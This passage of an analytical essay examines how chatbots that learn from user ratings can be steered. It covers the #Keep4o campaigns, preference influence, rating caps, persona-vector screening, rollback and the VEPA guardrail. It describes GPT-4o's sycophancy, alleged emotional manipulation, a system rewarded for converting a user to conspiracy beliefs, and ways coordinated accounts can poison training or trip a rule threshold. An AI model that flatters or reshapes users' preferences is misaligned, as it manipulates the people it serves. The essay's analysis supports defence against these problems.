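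OpenAI's researchers and a language model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI set other proposals aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. OpenAI's account includes no test of whether its models behaved differently after the guidelines changed.

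A follow-up post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes what participants wanted in an answer. They rated six criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Nobody else saw the added criteria, so the ratings cannot show whether one person's idea had wider support. Polis measures such support better because participants vote on each other's statements.

A random sample of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate a country's opinion to within about three percentage points, but it is much less useful for gathering specialised knowledge. If the illness in the invented case affects one person in 500, a survey of 1,000 would include about two patients. Another weakness is that the developer chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

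### The campaigns to keep GPT‑4o

When OpenAI released GPT‑5 in August 2025, it removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so despite a second campaign.

These users complained openly rather than secretly altering training data, and they got some of what they wanted. OpenAI (2026) said their feedback "directly shaped" GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, including changes to personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

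*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT‑4o for work or other tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. Claims about users' rights appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of the others. The two kinds of language are closely related, so this is weak evidence that the loss of choice made the protest grow. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

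Nobody knows how many people the campaign to keep GPT‑4o spoke for. Its petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Campaigners replied that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT‑5 automatically and that free users could not choose GPT‑4o at all. The 0.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people would have liked to use GPT‑4o.

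The campaign is open and, as far as anyone can tell, honest, but its demand is harder to judge. Many people valued GPT‑4o's warmth, but OpenAI withdrew one version of the model for flattering users. 量子位 reports that seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT‑4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. These are allegations, but they give developers reason to consider more than the number of signatures.

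It also matters whether campaigners want an option for themselves or a change for everyone. Keeping GPT‑4o available would have had little effect on people who did not choose it, though it would have cost OpenAI money and might have exposed the model's users to harm. Making later models warmer could affect everyone. The request to keep GPT‑4o was therefore easier to justify by its effect on others, but it eventually failed, while the campaigners' influence on later models lasted.

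In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group made a more limited demand, calling for OpenAI to publish GPT‑4o's parameters or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not responded by October. Anthropic had already promised in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Developers can still use GPT‑4o in their own software, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

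### When a system changes what people want

Some of GPT‑4o's defenders became attached to it by talking to it, so the system had influenced the preferences they later expressed. None of the five tests covers this influence. A person can be honest and open, use only one account, and still want something because interacting with the system led them to want it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Both requests are sincere, so the assistant cannot use sincerity to decide which to follow.

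In another example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He initially values exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he values further exposure at 100. Over three steps, the system's total reward is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it has an incentive to convert him. Scoring by his initial preferences would remove this incentive, as with Maya and her companion chatbot. But if Bob already believes the theories when training starts, the same rule makes the system keep showing them to him.

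We cannot tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. According to the paper, the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure, such as one about a shy person who learns to enjoy parties.

Developers who give full weight to the wishes of attached users have a reason to make more people attached, but if they discount those wishes, they can dismiss almost any complaint about a change to their product. They could partly solve this problem by asking new users what kinds of influence they would accept, then asking again months later. Approval both times is better evidence that the influence was acceptable than approval given only once. If the answers differ, someone still has to decide which to follow.

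### Who should decide

The argument for letting developers decide is that they answer for harm their products cause and can see risks that individual users cannot. When OpenAI reviewed the survey, it considered whether more permissive rules could enable mass manipulation, a risk nobody would notice by ranking four answers to one prompt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that the company keeps revising in response to real use and public feedback. The main objection is that developers also have commercial interests and can cite safety as the reason for a decision they made to save money.

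Users know their own needs and bear many of the consequences of a change. Lai argues that when people rely on a system or treat it as a companion, preserving their choice can matter as much as the technical result. Her suggestions include optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. But the users who speak up are not a random sample, and a system that suits them may harm others.

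The wider public includes people who never use a chatbot but are still affected by it, for instance when it influences how other people vote. A representative sample of the public has a better claim to speak for them than a company or a fan campaign. But its members may know little about the subject, and they may answer differently after using the system for a year. OpenAI's participants judged each prompt separately and did not weigh principles against each other.

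These views conflict less if different people decide different things. Users have the strongest claim over settings that mainly affect them, such as tone. A representative public should have more say over defaults that affect everyone, especially on political and moral questions that no expert can settle. Developers would still need the power to refuse dangerous changes, but they should publish their reasons so that others can challenge them. For the health assistant, this would mean letting patients raise the problem and having independent medical experts assess the evidence, so that the developer is not the only judge of whether its product's advice was wrong.

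## Safeguards for systems that keep learning from users

A rating passes through several steps before it changes what a chatbot tells other people, and the developer can intervene at each one. Every safeguard has a drawback, usually that it restrains honest users as well as hostile ones. Some safeguards that stop a lone attacker do little against a group, or against a fault that most users like.

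### Account checks and caps

Account checks make it harder for one person to pose as many. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, suggests verifying users' identities, logging their activity and banning users who appear malicious. It proposes these measures against people who attack a model through prompts, but they would also help against people who manipulate ratings. The checks fail when an attacker controls accounts that look genuine. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists accounts among the resources that attackers create, buy or steal. Strict checks also discourage people with a good reason to stay anonymous.

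A cap limits how much each account can contribute. If no ordinary user reaches the cap, all 150 ordinary ratings that the topic receives each week still count.

| Hostile accounts | Cap per account | Hostile ratings | Share of the topic's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (50 submitted) | 50 | 25% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3% |
| 20 | None (50 submitted each) | 1,000 | 87% |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 40% |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 50% |

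The cap leaves the lone user with almost no influence, but the group of twenty still supplies 40% of the ratings. Reducing the group to a minority can still matter a great deal. Suppose every rating compares the same two answers, and the assumptions of the earlier DPO example hold. Without the cap, the ideal model would favour the group's answer by more than 100 million to 1. With the cap, it would favour the other answer by 58 to 1. If the group added ten more accounts, the two sides would be level.

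The weekly cap on each user's ratings has to apply to each topic separately, because otherwise a campaigner could use the whole allowance on one subject. The system therefore has to sort ratings by topic, and a campaign that spans two categories gets two allowances. The cap also limits the people who know most about a subject. If twenty patients each reported twenty bad answers about their illness in one week, a cap of five would discard three-quarters of their reports.

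### Screening and weighting the data

NIST describes a screening method from research on spam filters that adds an example to the training data and excludes it if the model becomes less accurate. This works when the developer has test messages known to be spam or legitimate. It is much less useful for answers that favour landlords or tenants, because neither kind is simply correct. A single rating may also have no measurable effect even when a thousand similar ones would. Filters that score users have problems too, as the SafetyMix experiments showed with trolls who supplied every label on one kind of message.

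Developers can use persona vectors, which Anthropic published in 2025, to screen training data by its predicted effect on a model's character. A persona vector is a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activity when it is instructed to show the trait with its activity when it is instructed to show the opposite, much as Nadaf did with reckless and cautious speakers. The developer checks whether a set of training answers shows more of the pattern than the model's own answers to the same questions. If it does, training on the set will probably strengthen the trait.

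This works better against value-level steering than looking for false statements, because it can flag a set of answers even when each one seems acceptable. But the developer has to decide which traits to look for, and a check for sycophancy could easily miss a growing preference for landlords.

The developer could also give some sources more weight than others. Suppose it pays trusted reviewers for 30 labels on the topic and counts each one ten times. The twenty capped accounts then have 100 of the 550 units of weight, or 18% instead of 40%. But the reviewers have 55%, so their shared biases now matter more than anyone else's. If the service had 200 topics of this size, it would also need 6,000 paid labels a week.

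### Limiting each update

If hostile ratings get through, the developer can still limit how far each round of training moves the model. The penalty β in ordinary preference training does some of this. NIST also lists changes to the training method, such as adding noise, taking a vote among several models, or using a "trimmed" loss, which leaves out the examples that fit worst. Trimming can remove honest corrections along with false labels, because when a model is confidently wrong, complaints about the error are among the examples that fit worst.

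Limiting how much each update can change a system does not stop a group that keeps pushing in the same direction over many updates. Cursor can update its coding agent every five hours. Suppose a chatbot on the same schedule started with half its answers favouring landlords and half favouring tenants, and each update could raise the landlords' share by at most 0.1 percentage points. That share could still reach 55% after 50 updates, in less than eleven days.

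Measuring the change from a fixed earlier version would prevent this gradual build-up. It would eventually block legitimate improvements too, so someone has to decide when to accept a newer version as the reference point. A limit on the average change can also miss a large change on a small topic. If a topic accounts for 0.5% of all answers, the model could reverse every answer on that topic while changing only 0.5% of its answers overall. The theoretical bounds on regret have the same weakness.

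### Tests before release

According to NIST, standard performance measures usually reveal poisoning that damages a whole model, but targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Developers therefore need tests for particular kinds of behaviour, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, OpenAI announced changes to its release process. It would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when the trial with users looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, test directly for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a version in an "alpha" phase before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations,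 which it had not done for the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

These changes address what went wrong in April but are less certain to catch a different fault. A test for sycophancy finds only the kinds it was designed to detect, and testers may not resemble the few users a model has learned to exploit. Alpha volunteers probably like the product more than most users do, and a coordinated group could volunteer too. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything.

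The post describes intentions, so it cannot show whether the new process worked. The 2026 studies of sycophancy do not show this either, because they tested only finished models. Better evidence would be a record of which updates testers or sycophancy tests had stopped, and what was wrong with each.

Frequent updates make testing harder, even with automatic tests like Cursor's. If a developer released 33 updates a week and ran 100 tests before each one, a 5% chance of a false alarm per test would produce about 165 false alarms a week. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would leave about three, but the developer would then need more than twice as many answers from each version to detect the earlier shift from 50% to 55% in landlord disputes just as reliably.

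### Rollout, monitoring and rollback

In a staged rollout, a small random group gets the new version first while everyone else keeps the old one. This limits the damage from a bad update and gives the developer a fair comparison. For a service with 500 million weekly users, however, even 1% is 5 million people. Rare faults are hard to find. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case, but someone still has to recognise it. A trial of a few days would miss harm that develops over months, such as dependence on a companion chatbot.

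Monitoring continues after the release reaches everyone. Jackson and colleagues noticed that their agent was asking too many questions because they were already tracking how often it made edits. Monitoring has to use a measure other than the reward. A chart of thumbs-up ratings, for instance, might have made GPT‑4o's flattery look like progress. Users also lose some privacy if monitoring involves reading their conversations.

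A monitor that learns from the same users can go wrong along with the model. NIST describes a similar problem with programs that detect attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, because normal sensor readings change over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later misses a real attack. Similarly, an automatic judge that learned from users' ratings might start accepting flattery that it should report. The developer should therefore train the judge on separate data and change it less often than the model.

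Rollback restores an earlier version of the model but discards anything it has learned since. Rolling back GPT‑4o took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. If a fault went unnoticed for three weeks in a system that updated every five hours, the developer would have to discard about 100 updates.

The effect of a rollback can also be temporary. The hostile ratings are still in the log, so the next round of training may produce the same change unless the developer finds and removes them. NIST recommends tracking where training data came from and checking that nobody has altered it, which would help the developer find these ratings.

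### Making feedback wait for evidence

In most of these arrangements, new feedback can influence the next version as soon as it passes the filters. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter arrangement, in which feedback can suggest a new rule but the rule has no effect until enough evidence supports it. The system is a guardrail that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions, such as sending a file, without changing the agent's underlying model.

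A language model converts each action into a fixed set of fields, such as how sensitive the data is and whether the recipient works for the same organisation. The rules use these fields, so one might refuse any action that sends confidential data to an outsider. After each round, the system learns which of its decisions were wrong, and another language model proposes changes to the rules. An ordinary program then rejects any set of rules that is badly formed or contradicts itself. Among the sets that pass, the system looks for one that fixes recent mistakes without reversing decisions that were right.

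These checks do not show that a rule is correct, so each new rule also has to wait for evidence. The system estimates a rule's error rate from the labelled cases it covers:

estimated error rate ~ Beta(1 + contradicting cases, 1 + supporting cases)

The system estimates how often cases contradict a rule as a probability distribution, which narrows as cases accumulate. A rule becomes active when the distribution's median is at most 5%. That takes 13 supporting cases if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do. The system deactivates an active rule if later feedback contradicts it too often.

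Thirteen cases is not much evidence, because under the same formula there is still a 49% chance that the rule's true error rate is above 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 supporting cases. Nguyen and colleagues say they chose the looser setting so that the system could learn from sparse feedback.

They then tested the system with 10% of the feedback labels corrupted. All the corrupted labels were on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. They measured performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights decisions to allow and to refuse equally. VEPA's score rose from 0.68 to 0.83 over the test, while the best competing system reached 0.81. Two guardrails that store what they learn in ordinary language scored about 0.78 and 0.75.

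This is good evidence that the system could keep learning despite the false labels, but weak evidence that VEPA resists them better than every alternative, because its lead of 0.02 is no larger than the variation between runs in similar tests. The result also does not cover an attacker who deliberately tries to reach the threshold for activating a rule. Thirteen consistent false labels on a kind of action that nobody else has labelled could be enough to activate a bad one.

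The evidence requirement may also have contributed less than the other checks. In a test without deliberate corruption, removing it lowered the score by 0.03, while removing the program that checks for contradictions lowered the score by 0.13.

False labels can also keep good rules from working. Suppose a rule is always right but 10% of all labels are randomly reversed. As cases accumulate, the rule's estimated error rate will approach 10%, and the system will deactivate it. When Nguyen and colleagues tested this amount of random error, VEPA scored 0.81 and the two language-based guardrails scored 0.77 and 0.76. But the test included only actions covered by VEPA's active rules, so the result does not show whether VEPA had lost good rules. The developer could tolerate a higher error rate, but this would also make bad rules easier to activate.

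The same approach would be harder to apply to a chatbot's values. The guardrail's rules can refer only to fields its designers defined in advance, and it can only allow or refuse. A rule such as "Do not favour landlords" does not fit this form. A developer could still borrow the general idea by requiring support from many independent accounts before feedback on a subject enters training.

### Official guidance

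NIST says attackers can poison training on human feedback, partly because developers may deliberately collect data from many people. It recommends filtering training data, recording its origin, restricting access to it, and designing applications on the assumption that the model cannot be trusted. It cautions that many defences rest only on empirical evidence and may fail against new attacks.

The *ATLAS* entry on Tay, reproduced on PromptRiskDB, is less helpful. According to it, users' abuse and the "repeat after me" command skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated offensive language to innocent users without prompting. This account is much more definite than the evidence allows, and it could lead a developer to clean the training data when the copying command was the more urgent fault.

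The European Union's AI Act has a provision on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the appliedAI Institute's guide to the Act, explains that developers of high-risk systems that keep learning should design them to minimise this risk. The provision could cover a system that ranks job applicants, but it usually would not cover an ordinary chatbot. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Act's high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

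The Act also requires companies to monitor such systems after release, partly because some continue to learn, according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. Under the same recital, companies should have a way to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. A gradual shift in whose interests a system favours might never count as such an incident. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, so even companies that want to comply may find it hard to tell which measures are enough.

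### Freezing the model

A developer could avoid most of these problems by not training on users' feedback after release. Hostile ratings would then not affect the shared model, and testers could study one version for months. But users could still provoke bad replies within a conversation, as they did with Grok, or change what the system stores about them. The model would also keep any faults it already had. NIST points out that tests measure a system's weaknesses at one moment, and people may discover new attacks later.

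A frozen system can perform worse than one that keeps learning. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a language model that did not learn from feedback scored 0.71 over 30 rounds, while the systems that learned scored between 0.77 and 0.85. The test favoured learning because every action had a correct decision. Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real use also avoids the errors that come from simulating users, though the gains they report for Cursor's agent are small.

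The choice can differ by subject. Continued learning is easiest to justify when later events can show whether the feedback was right, as when a programmer runs the suggested code, and hardest on contested questions and topics with few ratings. In those harder cases, the developer could turn off automatic training on ratings and have people review complaints before changing anything. This would keep the vitamin seller's 500 accounts from changing the health assistant directly, but the patients with a real complaint would have to wait for someone to read it.
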